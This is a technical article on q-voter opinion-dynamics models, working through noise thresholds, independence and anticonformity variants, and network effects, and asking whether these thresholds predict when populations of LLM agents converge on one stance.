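# Does the q-voter model's threshold predict when LLM agents converge on one stance?

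## What would it mean for the q-voter model to predict a population of LLM agents?

The q-voter model is a simple mathematical model of how opinions change in a group. Each member, or agent, holds one of two stances. From time to time an agent looks at the stances of q others, and if all q agree, it copies them. Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras (2009) introduced the model in *The non-linear q-voter model* as a variation on an older model from statistical physics. It belongs to opinion dynamics, the study of how individual and public opinion change over time, which Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) review at length in *Opinion dynamics*.

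The physicists designed the q-voter model with people in mind, but a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot, can take a person's place in it. An LLM agent is a language model prompted to hold a stance, read its peers' stances and then state its own again. The question is whether the q-voter formulas can predict when a population of such agents will settle on one stance and when it will stay divided.

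A simulation of such a population repeats one step many times. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) uses a minimal version of this step. A program picks one agent at random and sends it a list of all the other agents, each with a random name and the stance it currently supports. The prompt asks the agent which stance it wants to support, and the reply becomes its new stance. The agent isn't told its own current stance and remembers nothing of earlier steps. The two stances are meaningless letters, because language models strongly favour words such as "Yes". In a population of N agents, N steps make one round, so each agent has one turn per round on average.

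The outcome matters because people often treat agreement among agents as evidence. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that model debates and committee votes both assume that several agreeing agents are better evidence than one answer. But copies of one model share its biases, so their agreement may be no better evidence than the same agent answering many times. Contact between agents can make this worse. In 98 of the 108 comparisons that Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) report in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, groups of agents ended up less diverse than the same agents working alone. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes the risk that agents seem independent while relying on the same evidence. A University of Konstanz press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence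 is more effective at building consensus*, mentions follow-up work in which groups of agents agreed completely but were wrong. If there are settings at which a population will agree on something whatever its merits, it would be useful to know where they begin.

### From copying one peer to copying q

*Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) describes the older voter model, which repeats two steps until everyone agrees: pick a voter at random, then have that voter adopt the stance of a random neighbour. A finite population always reaches agreement, but which stance wins is random. If 30% of the voters start with stance A, the whole population ends up with A with probability 0.3. In a population of N voters where everyone can meet everyone and a share x starts with A, the average time to agreement is −N[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)] rounds. For 1,000 voters who start evenly split, that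 is about 693 rounds.

The q-voter model replaces the voter model's single neighbour with a panel of q peers. If the panel is unanimous, the agent takes the panel's stance. If the panel is split, the agent reverses its own stance with probability ε, the model's noise level, and otherwise keeps it. When q = 1, the panel cannot be split, so ε has no effect and the rule is the same as the voter model's.

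Ten agents are enough to see it work. Suppose agents 1 to 6 hold A and agents 7 to 10 hold B, with q = 3 and ε = 0.1. Four updates might go like this:

| Update | Agent picked | Panel | Result | A / B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (holds B) | 1, 3, 6: all A | Unanimous: agent 8 switches to A | 7 / 3 |
| 2 | 2 (holds A) | 4, 5, 9: A, A, B | Split: the one-in-ten chance fails, agent 2 keeps A | 7 / 3 |
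| 3 | 5 (holds A) | 1, 3, 10: A, A, B | Split: the one-in-ten chance comes up, agent 5 switches to B | 6 / 4 |
| 4 | 1 (holds A) | 7, 9, 10: all B | Unanimous: agent 1 switches to B | 5 / 5 |

In the third update, agent 5 moved against two of its three panel members. It could do so because a panel influences an agent in this model only when it is unanimous. In the fourth update, an agent joined the smaller camp by luck, and we can calculate how likely that was.

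When six agents hold A and four hold B, each agent has nine peers, and there are 84 ways to choose three of them. An agent holding B gets an all-A panel in 20 of those, while an agent holding A gets an all-B panel in only 4. The program picks a B agent with probability 0.4 and an A agent with probability 0.6. In each update, A therefore gains a supporter from a unanimous panel with probability 0.4 × 20/84, about 0.095, and loses one with probability 0.6 × 4/84, about 0.029, so the larger camp tends to grow. Under plain one-peer copying, the two probabilities are 0.4 × 6/9 and 0.6 × 4/9, which are equal, so neither camp has an advantage. Starnini and colleagues distinguish more generally between models that reach consensus by chance and models that reach it through steady drift.

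Noise, by contrast, tends to shrink A's lead. Split panels turn more A agents than B agents, mostly because there are more A agents. At 6 to 4, A loses a supporter to a split panel with probability 0.5ε and gains one with probability 0.3ε, a net loss of 0.2ε. Unanimous panels give A a net gain of about 0.067, so the two effects cancel when ε is 1/3. The lead tends to grow below that value and shrink above it. Castellano and colleagues obtain the same value for q = 3 in a large population.

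### Disorder, majority and the threshold between them

One can track each agent's opinion in a group of ten, but for larger populations physicists usually track only the share x of agents who hold A, or the collective opinion m = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 (all B) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (all A). The group of six and four has x = 0.6 and m = 0.2. Tracking only the share is called the mean-field approximation. It assumes that any agent can meet any other, so the chance of drawing an A supporter is x. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2019), in *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation*, note that the approximation becomes exact when all members of the system interact with each other. The LLM agents of De Marzo and colleagues meet that condition because each one sees the whole list, but agents on a grid, who see only four neighbours, do not.

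A population can end up in disorder, meaning a lasting near-even split with m fluctuating around zero, in a majority, meaning a lasting lead for one stance, or in consensus, with every agent on the same side. In the original model, a finite population in disorder eventually reaches consensus after an unlikely run of updates. The average wait for that run grows exponentially with the number of agents, so disorder in a large population is effectively permanent. Consensus is final in that model because no panel can contain a dissenter. In later versions, agents sometimes ignore or oppose the panel, so consensus is no longer final, and a population can keep a stable majority without reaching consensus.

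The threshold is the parameter value at which an even split changes between stable and unstable. The split is stable if a small lead for A, say m = 0.02, tends to die away. If such a lead tends to grow, the split is unstable and the population moves toward a majority or consensus.

The threshold depends on both q, the number of peers in an agent's panel, and the noise level ε. An even split becomes unstable when ε falls below 1/2 for q = 2 and below 1/3 for q = 3. So at ε = 0.4, a population with panels of two comes to agree and one with panels of three stays divided. At ε = 0.2 both agree, and at ε = 0.6 neither does. Bigger panels make agreement harder in this model because they are less often unanimous. A panel also has a whole number of members, so q cannot rise gradually to a critical value. Castellano and colleagues observe that the formulas do accept fractional q.

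The transition at a threshold can be continuous or discontinuous. In a continuous transition the majority grows gradually from zero, so m is small just past the threshold and rises as the noise falls further. In a discontinuous transition a large majority appears at once. Discontinuous transitions typically have a range of settings at which the even split and the majority are both stable, so the final state there depends on where the population started.

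All of this is exact only for an infinitely large population. In a finite one, chance fluctuations make the change more gradual, though according to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) they only round off a transition and do not remove it. A crossover is a smooth change that looks like a transition. It may stay smooth however large the population grows, or it may be a real transition blurred by small numbers. Repeating the experiment with more agents can distinguish the two, because the change gets steeper if there is a real threshold. De Nobili did this with small open models on a grid and concluded that the agents showed crossovers and no genuine transition.

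### Three meanings of "abruptly"

People say that a population of agents "abruptly" converges, and they may mean at least three things by it.

One is a jump in the final state when a setting changes slightly. For example, a very large population with q = 3 ends in consensus at ε = 0.32 but stays near an even split at ε = 0.34. Both runs may unfold slowly, and the jump shows up only when their final states are compared.

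Another is speed, meaning that one population at fixed settings reaches agreement quickly. Castellano and colleagues measured this for q = 4. At low noise, the time to consensus grew with the logarithm of the population size, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 would only about double it. At high noise, the time grew exponentially with population size. A fast run means that the settings are well inside the region where agreement is stable. It doesn't show what happens at the edge of that region, including whether the majority there grows gradually or appears at once.

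The word can also describe a population that already has a majority for A and suddenly switches to B under outside pressure, for instance from a slanted news feed or from newcomers who never change their stance. Redner gives a mild version of this in the voter model, where a small fraction of very stubborn voters can make their stance almost certain to win, even against a large initial majority. The majority can also change sides without outside pressure, as it did from time to time in the 200-agent simulations in *Phase transitions in the q-voter model with two types of stochastic driving* (Nyczka, Sznajd-Weron and Cisło, 2012). The q-voter threshold concerns what happens to an even split when nothing favours either stance. The pressure needed to overturn an existing majority has to be calculated separately.

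### What a successful prediction needs

To usefully predict the behavior of a population of LLM agents, the q-voter model should correctly predict where the threshold lies, which way it moves as q changes, and what kind of transition occurs there. Convergence alone would be very weak evidence for the model, because the plain voter model also converges in any finite population and has no threshold.

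Predicting the threshold means measuring how individual agents respond to panels, computing from those measurements where an even split should become unstable, and only then running the population. This is more feasible with LLM agents than with people. Redner criticizes voter-type models for not being calibrated against real social data. Fadel and colleagues note that an LLM agent's update rule is not written down anywhere either. But an experimenter can show the same panel to the same model a thousand times and count the replies. The measured responses may still fit the q-voter rule poorly. For example, an agent that is not told its current stance has no way to keep it when the panel is split.

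The direction of change with q is a sharper test, because it depends on the type of noise. Nyczka and colleagues compared agents who sometimes choose independently of the panel with agents who sometimes do the opposite of what a unanimous panel does. As q grows, the population tolerates less noise if agents choose independently, but more if they oppose the panel. Anyone testing "the q-voter model" therefore has to say which version they mean. Starnini and colleagues warn that several different models go by nearly the same name, and advise readers to check the exact update rule.

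Two different rules can share a threshold even if one produces a gradual transition and the other a jump. The threshold depends only on how strongly agents respond to a panel when the population is close to evenly split, because that determines whether a tiny lead grows. Whether the lead soon stops growing or becomes a large majority depends on how agents respond when the split is less even. A correct threshold would therefore be decent evidence that the agents' response near an even split has been measured well, but rather weak evidence for the unanimity rule in particular.

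Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron wrote in 2019 that laboratory experiments with human subjects could in principle test both how the threshold moves with q and what kind of transition occurs, but that nobody had yet designed an experiment confirming the model's results. There also seems to be no published study that varies q for LLM agents and checks the outcome against the formulas. The existing evidence is less direct. It consists of measurements of how single agents respond to their peers, and population experiments that researchers have compared with related models.

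## Where is the threshold in the original q-voter model?

The thresholds quoted so far, 1/2 for panels of two and 1/3 for panels of three, come from a short calculation that works for panels of any size. It needs only the assumption that anyone can meet anyone and the update rule of Castellano and colleagues, in which an agent copies a unanimous panel and otherwise reverses its stance with probability ε.

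The update rule treats all split panels alike. An agent who holds B and consults five peers is equally likely to switch to A whether four of them hold A or only one does. The rule also treats all unanimous panels alike, so two peers who agree with each other are as persuasive as ten. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron trace the emphasis on unanimity to experiments with people, who conform far less when the group around them is divided. In those experiments, three to five people were also more persuasive than one or two, which the rule leaves out.

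### From one agent to the whole population

Let x be the share of an agent's peers who disagree with it. The panel unanimously disagrees with the agent with probability x^q and unanimously agrees with probability (1 − x)^q. Otherwise it is split. The probability that the agent changes its stance in one update is therefore

f(x) = x^q + ε[1 − x^q − (1 − x)^q].

The formula allows the program to draw the same peer twice, which makes almost no difference in a large population where everyone can meet everyone. When nobody disagrees, f is zero, so a population that reaches consensus stays there.

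Now let x be the share of the population holding A. An agent who holds B disagrees with a share x of the others and switches with probability f(x). An agent who holds A disagrees with a share 1 − x and switches with probability f(1 − x). The program picks a B agent with probability 1 − x and an A agent with probability x, so on average x changes per round by

v(x) = (1 − x) f(x) − x f(1 − x).

Physicists call v the drift. Substituting f and collecting terms gives

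v(x) = [(1 − x)x^q − x(1 − x)^q] − ε(2x − 1)[1 − x^q − (1 − x)^q].

For q above 1, the part without ε is how much the larger camp gains from unanimous panels, and the part with ε is how much it loses from split panels.

At x = 1/2 both parts vanish whatever the noise, so an even split can always persist if nothing disturbs it. Its stability depends on the sign of v close by. Suppose A has a small lead, x = (1 + m)/2. To first order in m, unanimous panels add m(q − 1)/2^q to x per round, and split panels remove εm(1 − 2/2^q). The lead grows if the gain exceeds the loss, and the two are equal at

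ε1 = (q − 1)/(2^q − 2).

| q | Chance that a panel is split in an evenly divided population | ε1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| 4 | 7/8 | 3/14 ≈ 0.214 |
| 5 | 15/16 | 2/15 ≈ 0.133 |

The pull of unanimous panels is m/4 with either two or three peers, so the threshold falls between them only because more panels are split. From four peers on, the pull weakens too. *Mean-field analysis of the q-voter model on networks* (Moretti, Liu and colleagues, 2013) gives the formula's denominator as 2^q − 1, but its own value of 3/14 for q = 4 requires 2^q − 2.

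### Three peers produce consensus where four do not

A noise level of ε = 0.3 is below the threshold for panels of three and above the threshold for panels of four. The table shows the effect on a large population in which 60% hold A.

| | q = 3 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Panels that are all A | 21.6% | 13.0% |
| Panels that are all B | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Split panels | 72.0% | 84.5% |
| A's net gain from unanimous panels, per 1,000 updates | 48.0 | 36.5 |
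| A's net loss to split panels, per 1,000 updates | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Overall change for A | +4.8 | −14.2 |

With three peers, a small lead grows by about 5% per round and doubles in 14 rounds. Starting from 60% A, integrating the drift shows the population reaching 99% A after about 64 rounds. With four peers, a small lead shrinks by about 15% per round and halves in fewer than five rounds.

Moretti and colleagues simulated this case, q = 4 at ε = 0.30, in populations where everyone could meet everyone. They measured the exit probability, which is the chance that the whole population holds A when it reaches consensus. As they enlarged the population, that chance approached 1/2 whatever A's starting share, because the population lost all trace of its initial majority long before a chance run of updates produced consensus.

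### When the starting split decides the outcome

Like the even split, consensus has a stability condition. Suppose nearly everyone holds A and a tiny share y holds B. Almost every B agent meets a unanimous A panel and converts, so B loses about y per round. An A agent finds a dissenter in its panel with probability of about qy and then reverses with probability ε, so B gains about εqy. Dissent dies out if the gain is smaller than the loss, which requires ε to be below 1/q. Moretti and colleagues obtain the same limit. Castellano and colleagues call this second threshold ε2, and their formula for it matches 1/q for panels of two to five. For larger panels it falls below 1/q, because they approximated the drift by its leading terms in m. Their formula gives 0.160 instead of the exact 0.167 for q = 6, and 0.048 instead of 0.1 for q = 10.

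For q = 2 and q = 3 the two thresholds coincide, so as the noise falls, the even split becomes unstable at the same noise level where consensus becomes stable. At that level the drift is zero for every x, so a stance's chance of winning equals its starting share, as in the plain voter model.

When q is a fraction between 2 and 3, lowering the noise makes the even split unstable before it makes consensus stable. Between those two noise levels, the population settles on a majority short of consensus, which grows gradually as the noise falls. Having some agents consult two peers and others three doesn't reproduce this behavior, because the drifts for q = 2 and q = 3 have the same shape, and so does their average.

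For q above 3, consensus becomes stable while the even split is still stable. (Fractional values between 1 and 2 behave in the same way.) With panels of four, this happens for ε between 3/14 and 1/4. A population in that range goes to consensus if its initial majority is large enough and drifts back to an even split if it isn't. Moretti and colleagues derive the boundary, which in terms of the collective opinion is m² = (14ε − 3)/(1 − 2ε). It gives these values:

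| ε, with q = 4 | Starting share the larger camp must exceed to win |
|---|---|
| below 0.214 | 50% |
| 0.22 | 69% |
| 0.23 | 82% |
| 0.24 | 92% |
| above 0.25 | no majority is enough |

The boundary was checked by simulation at one point, ε = 13/58 (about 0.224), where it should lie at 75%. As the population grew, majorities above 75% won and smaller ones faded.

This range widens quickly with panel size, from 0.133–0.2 for panels of five to about 0.009–0.1 for panels of ten. With ten peers and ε = 0.05, a camp needs roughly 84% of the agents at the start to win. Two experimenters using identical agents could therefore report very different thresholds if one began with an even split and the other with a lopsided one.

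*Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral, 2025) uses a single threshold. It treats the drift as the slope of a landscape in which stable states are valleys, and places the transition where the valleys at the even split and at consensus are equally deep. For q = 4, this gives 5/22, or about 0.227. This is a reasonable way to classify transitions, but at ε = 0.22 a large population that starts evenly split will stay near the even split, even though the consensus valley is deeper. The relevant threshold for when such a population starts to converge is therefore 3/14, or about 0.214.

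For every whole-number q above 1, the original model's final state jumps from an even split to consensus. The size of the panel determines whether the starting split affects where the jump occurs.

### How long consensus takes

For a population that starts evenly split, the time to consensus grows logarithmically with population size below ε1 and exponentially above it. Below ε1, a small lead multiplies by a roughly constant factor each round, and near the end the number of dissenters also shrinks by a constant factor, so a tenfold larger population needs only a fixed number of extra rounds. Above ε1, the drift works against consensus, and the population can reach it only through chance fluctuations. In their review, Starnini and colleagues reverse the two cases and report quick consensus at high ε, but the derivation and simulations in the 2009 paper clearly show that consensus is quick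 at low ε.

Exactly at the threshold, the time to consensus depends on q. For q = 4, Moretti and colleagues find that it takes about √(7πN) rounds from an even split, which is 47 rounds for 100 agents and 470 for 10,000. For q = 3, their solution gives about 0.85N, or 85 rounds for 100 agents and 8,500 for 10,000. Consensus takes longer for q = 3 because there is no drift at the threshold, so the population can reach it only by chance. For q = 4, chance only has to produce a modest lead, which drift then increases until all agents agree.

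These times matter for experiments that run for a fixed number of rounds. At q = 3 and ε = 0.3, 10,000 agents starting from an exact even split will eventually reach consensus, but the drift and the size of the random fluctuations imply that after 20 rounds the typical split is still only about 55 to 45. A run that stopped there could easily be mistaken for disorder. In small populations, disorder can instead be mistaken for a move toward consensus. With q = 4 and noise between 3/14 and 1/4, Castellano and colleagues saw a crossover in the consensus times, which grew exponentially only in larger populations.

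### Grids and networks

All these results assume that any agent can meet any other. Castellano and colleagues also simulated a square grid of 5,000 by 5,000 agents, each of whom drew its panel from its four nearest neighbours, with repeats allowed. For q = 4 they found one threshold near 1/4 and no range in which the starting split mattered. They attribute this to chance, which can carry the population from an even split to consensus but never back. On a grid this happens locally. Some patch of agents eventually agrees by chance, and because agents deep inside it have no neighbours who disagree, the patch can only dissolve from its edges.

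Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Universal and non-universal features of the generalized voter class for ordering dynamics*, located this threshold much more precisely, at 0.24985 ± 0.00005. They started every run with 25% of the agents holding A and recorded how often A won on larger and larger grids. As the grid grows, A's chance of winning falls toward zero below the threshold, rises toward 1/2 above it, and levels off at the threshold itself. The method would suit LLM agents too, since it uses only final outcomes. The 2009 paper had reported that a stance's chance of winning at the threshold equals its starting share, but the new simulations corrected this to about 22% from a start of 25%. The smaller camp shrinks slightly in the first 50 rounds or so, before neighbours' stances become correlated, and after that neither side has an advantage.

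The noise level matters much less on a line, where each agent has only two neighbours. At ε = 1/2 the rule behaves like the plain voter model for any q, but the population reaches consensus both above and below that value, so ε = 1/2 doesn't separate consensus from lasting division.

Allowing an agent to draw the same neighbour twice makes little difference on the square grid for panels of two or three, but for q = 4 it determines whether the grid can order. Without repeats, an agent consults each of its four neighbours exactly once, and Castellano and colleagues found that the grid then stays disordered at every noise level. The neighbours of an agent at the edge of a cluster nearly always include both opinions, and the rule treats a three-to-one split the same whichever opinion has the majority. An LLM agent that reads each of its four neighbours' stances once is in the same position, so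 if it followed the unanimity rule, its grid would never reach agreement.

Networks with random links lie between the grid and the fully mixed population. Moretti and colleagues simulated networks in which every agent has four randomly assigned neighbours and repeats are allowed. The threshold was 0.3495 for q = 3, slightly above the 1/3 of the fully mixed case. For q = 4 it was about 0.247, and again there was no range in which the starting state affected the outcome. The standard approximation for networks overestimated both thresholds. It gave 0.417 for q = 3 and about 0.36 for q = 4, and the q = 4 figure is almost 50% above the simulated value. Starnini and colleagues consider the joint effect of q and network structure an open question for networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others.

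A limited view therefore shifts the threshold only a little for q = 3. For q = 4, it can also remove the dependence on the starting split or prevent agreement altogether. An experimenter would need to simulate the actual network and way of drawing panels, because the fully mixed formula may not apply.

### One name for several rules

The name "q-voter model" is used for several rules, which have different thresholds or none. Mathematicians often use it for a rule in which an agent switches at a rate equal to the share of disagreeing neighbours raised to the power q, with no panels or ε. *A complete convergence theorem for the q-voter model* (Cox and Perkins, 2023) uses the name this way and credits the rule to Nettle and to Abrams and Strogatz, who studied how languages die out. In this rule q can be any non-negative number, and the threshold is q = 1. Cox and Perkins prove that on an infinite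 two-dimensional grid, both stances can coexist indefinitely if q is slightly below 1, because locally rare stances then gain an advantage. They expect one stance to take over when q is above 1, but the tools to prove it don't seem to exist yet. Llabrés and colleagues call the same rule the "nonlinear voter model", write its exponent as α, and keep "nonlinear q-voter model" for the 2009 rule with ε.

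Other variants change what a split panel does. *Persistence probability based dynamics and phase diagrams in biased q-voter models* (Pradhan, Mullick and Sen, 2026) studies two. In one, the chance of reversing after a split panel depends on the stance the agent already holds, and the 2009 model is the special case where both chances are equal. In the other, a split panel can still persuade the agent. If the two stances carry equal weight and n of the q panel members hold A, the agent adopts A with probability n/q. Averaged over all panels, this probability is x, so the population follows the plain voter model for any q and has no noise threshold. The thresholds of 1/3 and 3/14 therefore depend heavily on the assumption that a split panel gives an agent no guidance.

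The most common change to the original model in physics is to set ε to zero, so that a split panel changes nothing. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron note that most later q-voter papers do this. The original rule then has no threshold, because every fully mixed population with q of 2 or more moves toward consensus. Panels of two and three produce the same drift, x(1 − x)(2x − 1). A transition in these papers therefore requires another source of disorder, usually agents who sometimes ignore or oppose their panel.

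## How do independent choices and rejection of peers move the threshold?

Nyczka and colleagues studied both of these sources of disorder with ε set to zero. In their independence variant, each agent ignores its panel with probability p and picks one of the two stances at random. In their anticonformity variant, each agent with a unanimous panel takes the opposite stance with probability p. In both variants, the agent otherwise copies its panel if the panel is unanimous.

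Suppose p is 0.3 and an agent holds A. If its whole panel also holds A, the agent switches to B with probability 0.15 under independence and 0.3 under anticonformity. If the panel is split, the agent still switches with probability 0.15 under independence but can't switch under anticonformity.

Earlier work had treated both kinds of nonconformity as a sort of social temperature, and Nyczka and colleagues expected them to have similar effects. They were therefore surprised that larger panels had opposite effects in the two cases.

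### Calculating the two thresholds

The calculation follows the one for ε. When a share x of agents holds A, conformity changes x per round by (1 − p)[(1 − x)x^q − x(1 − x)^q]. Independent choices pull x back toward 1/2 by p(x − 1/2). Anticonformity pulls it back by p[x^(q+1) − (1 − x)^(q+1)]. The first term is x^(q+1) because an agent abandons A through anticonformity only if it and all q panel members hold A.

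If A has a small lead m, conformity adds (1 − p)(q − 1)m/2^q to x per round. Independence removes pm/2, and anticonformity removes p(q + 1)m/2^q. Setting gain equal to loss gives the thresholds:

- independence: p* = (q − 1)/(q − 1 + 2^(q−1))
- anticonformity: p* = (q − 1)/(2q)

An even split is unstable when p is below p*.

| q | p* with independence | p* with anticonformity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
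| 3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| 4 | 3/11 ≈ 0.273 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 5 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 2/5 = 0.400 |
| 6 | 5/37 ≈ 0.135 | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 |
| 7 | 3/35 ≈ 0.086 | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 |

At p = 0.3, increasing the panel from three peers to four therefore dissolves the majority if agents choose independently. If they oppose their panels instead, increasing the panel from two peers to three creates a majority. The next table shows what happens per 1,000 updates when 60% of a large population holds A.

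| At p = 0.3 | Independence, q = 3 | Independence, q = 4 | Anticonformity, q = 2 | Anticonformity, q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's net gain from conformity | 33.6 | 25.5 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| A's net loss to nonconformity | 30.0 | 30.0 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Overall change for A | +3.6 | −4.5 | −12.0 | +2.4 |

Under independence, the loss is the same for every q because an independent agent ignores its panel. Conformity, however, weakens once the panel reaches four peers.

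Anticonformity also needs a unanimous panel, so it too weakens as panels grow. Conformity changes a stance only if the agent disagrees with its panel, and anticonformity only if the agent agrees. The two cases are equally likely in an exactly even population, so Nyczka and colleagues are not quite right to argue that anticonformity weakens faster because it takes q + 1 agreeing agents, counting the agent itself, while conformity takes only q. The two respond differently to a small lead. When A is ahead, all-A panels become more common, but conformity has fewer B agents left to convert, while anticonformity has more A agents to turn. Their responses are in the ratio q − 1 to q + 1, which is 1 to 3 for panels of two and 3 to 5 for panels of four, so conformity's response gets closer to anticonformity's as panels grow.

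The 2012 paper also has a second version of anticonformity, which Llabrés and colleagues use. In this version, an agent always conforms to a panel that unanimously disagrees with it and, with probability p, opposes a panel that unanimously agrees with it. The threshold is (q − 1)/(q + 1), which for q = 3 is 0.5 instead of 0.333. Only the ratio of opposition to conformity matters, so the two versions describe the same behaviour on different scales. But someone who put a measured rejection rate into the wrong formula could easily predict the wrong outcome.

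Agents might also do both. Abramiuk-Szurlej (2025), in *The impact of anticonformity on the diffusion of innovation*, combines all three responses in one equation. Suppose agents conform with probability c, oppose with probability a and choose independently with probability i, without favouring either stance. The even split is then unstable if

c(q − 1) > a(q + 1) + i·2^(q−1).

With c = 0.7 and a = i = 0.15, this holds for panels of three and four but not for panels of two or five, so agreement would appear as panels grew from two to three and disappear as they grew from four to five. An experimenter who tried only q = 2 and q = 5 would wrongly conclude that panel size made no difference.

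### How large the majority is

Below the threshold the population settles on a majority, and some agents always dissent. For q = 3 with independence, gain and loss balance at

x(1 − x) = p/(2(1 − p)).

At p = 0.3 this gives a split of 69 to 31, and at p = 0.1 it gives 94 to 6. Individual agents keep changing sides, but the proportions stay about the same. The equation is the same for q = 2, so under independence it makes no difference whether agents consult two peers or three.

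With anticonformity and q = 3, the balance is at x(1 − x) = p/(1 + p), which gives a split of 64 to 36 at p = 0.3 and 90 to 10 at p = 0.1. Counting only unanimous outcomes as agreement would probably miss all of these majorities in a large population. Short runs could miss them too, because at p = 0.3 and q = 3 a small lead grows as slowly in either variant as in the original model at ε = 0.3.

### When the majority appears at once

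Under independence, panels of up to five give a continuous transition, and larger panels give a discontinuous one. The reason is in the next term of the calculation. Including the third power of m, conformity adds to x per round

(1 − p)(q − 1)/2^q × [m + q(q − 5)m³/6].

Independence reduces the lead m by pm/2, an amount proportional to the lead. If q is below 5, the m³ term in the gain from conformity is negative, so each increase in the lead adds less to that gain than the last. When p is just below the threshold, gain and loss therefore balance at a small majority. If q is above 5, the m³ term is positive, so a lead that starts to grow speeds up and stops only when very few dissenters are left to convert. With panels of six, the population goes from an even split to a majority of about 86% as p falls below 0.135.

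The transitions are continuous for q ≤ 5, according to both the derivation in the 2012 paper and a separate analysis by Llabrés and colleagues. The 2012 paper's abstract mistakenly gives the range as q above 5.

Panels of five are a borderline case in which the m³ term vanishes. The exact solution is m⁴ = (1 − 5p)/(1 − p), so the majority grows from zero, but very steeply. At p = 0.19, only 0.01 below the threshold, the split is 75 to 25. With panels of three, the split at the same distance below the threshold is about 61 to 39. In an experiment that varied p in steps of 0.05, the transition for q = 5 would look like a jump.

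Anticonformity gives a continuous transition for every q. When panels are large, conformity still strengthens as the majority's lead grows, but so does the opposition to it, because a larger majority produces more of the unanimous panels that anticonformists reject. At the threshold, the m³ terms always add up to a negative number. For panels of seven, the split at 0.01 below each threshold is about 55 to 45 with anticonformity and 95 to 5 with independence.

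The boundary between q = 5 and q = 6 is specific to this rule. In *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026), each agent has a private opinion as well as an expressed one, and the transition is already discontinuous at q = 4.

### Metastability and hysteresis

With independence and panels of six or more, there is a range of p in which an even split and a large majority both survive small disturbances. The range runs from 0.135 to 0.151 for panels of six, and from 0.086 to 0.123 for panels of seven. Which state a large population reaches depends on where it starts:

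| p, with independence and q = 7 | Starting share the larger camp must exceed | Share at which its majority then settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 58% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 65% | 91% |
| 0.11 | 70% | 89% |
| 0.12 | 77% | 86% |

A state is metastable if it survives small disturbances but another state is more stable. An infinite population would stay in a metastable state forever, while a finite one eventually leaves it through a chance fluctuation. For q = 7, the even split is metastable in the lower part of the range, and the majority is metastable in the upper part. The two are about equally stable near p = 0.111. Nyczka and colleagues simulated 200 agents at this value, and the population moved back and forth between an A majority, a B majority and an even split.

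Hysteresis means that a population's state depends on its history. Suppose an experimenter slowly raises p in a large population with panels of seven and a clear majority. The majority shrinks gradually to about 82% and then collapses when p passes 0.123. If the experimenter then lowers p, the population stays evenly split until p falls below 0.086, when a majority of about 93% appears.

Nyczka and colleagues give the formula for p* only up to q = 5. The transition is discontinuous for larger panels, and they, like Llabrés and colleagues, locate a discontinuous transition at the noise level where the two states are equally stable. For these panels, the formula still gives the noise level below which an even split is unstable.

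Under independence, a small population has nearly the same threshold as an infinite one. For 50 agents with panels of four, the correction that Llabrés and colleagues derive lowers the threshold from 0.273 to about 0.267.

### Fixed roles instead of random behaviour

So far, every agent has had the same chance of conforming in each update. Agents could instead have permanent roles, with a share p of the population never conforming and everyone else always conforming. Physicists call the random version "annealed" and the permanent version "quenched". Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron relate the choice between them to a long debate in psychology over whether personality or situation better explains behaviour.

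Permanent roles change nothing under anticonformity. In *Nonlinear q-voter model from the quenched perspective*, Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2020) note from earlier work that such roles remove the discontinuous transitions under independence. *Pair approximation for the q-voter models with quenched disorder on networks* (2021) adds that they widen the range of noise in which a majority can exist.

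A short calculation shows how much they widen it. Permanently independent agents divide evenly between A and B whatever the others do. If a share x of the whole population holds A, the conformists settle at a share of x^q/(x^q + (1 − x)^q). A small lead in the population therefore produces a lead q times as large among the conformists, who make up 1 − p of all agents. The lead sustains itself if q(1 − p) is greater than 1, so the threshold is

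p* = (q − 1)/q.

When a fixed share p of agents always choose independently and the rest never do, the threshold is 0.667 for panels of three and 0.75 for panels of four. When every agent instead chooses independently with probability p, the threshold is lower and falls as the panel size q grows, from 0.333 to 0.273. At p = 0.3 and q = 4, the population reaches a majority of about 85% if the independent agents are fixed, but stays evenly split if independence is random.

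When independence is random, every supporter of the majority eventually leaves it by chance and then needs a unanimous panel to bring it back, which can take a long time if panels are large. A permanent conformist keeps its stance whenever its panel is split, so large panels delay its conversion but don't reverse it.

The direction in which the threshold moves with q therefore tests the independence variant only if the agents are alike. Copies of one LLM with the same prompt should be nearly alike. A population that mixes models or personas may behave more like one with permanent roles, and the threshold could then move the other way.

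Jędrzejewski and Mendes (2026), in *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics*, derive a general condition under which permanent roles and random behaviour give the same result. For the rules here, the probability that an agent holding A switches to B, plus the probability that an agent holding B switches to A, must be the same under both of an agent's possible behaviours. Conformity and anticonformity meet this condition because both need a unanimous panel, so the sum is x^q + (1 − x)^q for each. For independence the sum is 1, so pairing it with conformity fails the condition. Where the condition holds, only the average tendency to conform matters, however much individuals differ, and the population can't oscillate.

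### Panels of different sizes

It may take more peers to make an agent adopt their stance than to make it oppose them. *Discontinuous phase transitions in the q-voter model with generalized anticonformity* (Abramiuk-Szurlej, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2021) gives conformity and anticonformity separate panel sizes. Anticonformity can then also produce a discontinuous transition, but only if the conformity panel is larger by at least three or four members. For example, if agents oppose panels of four, they must conform to panels of at least seven.

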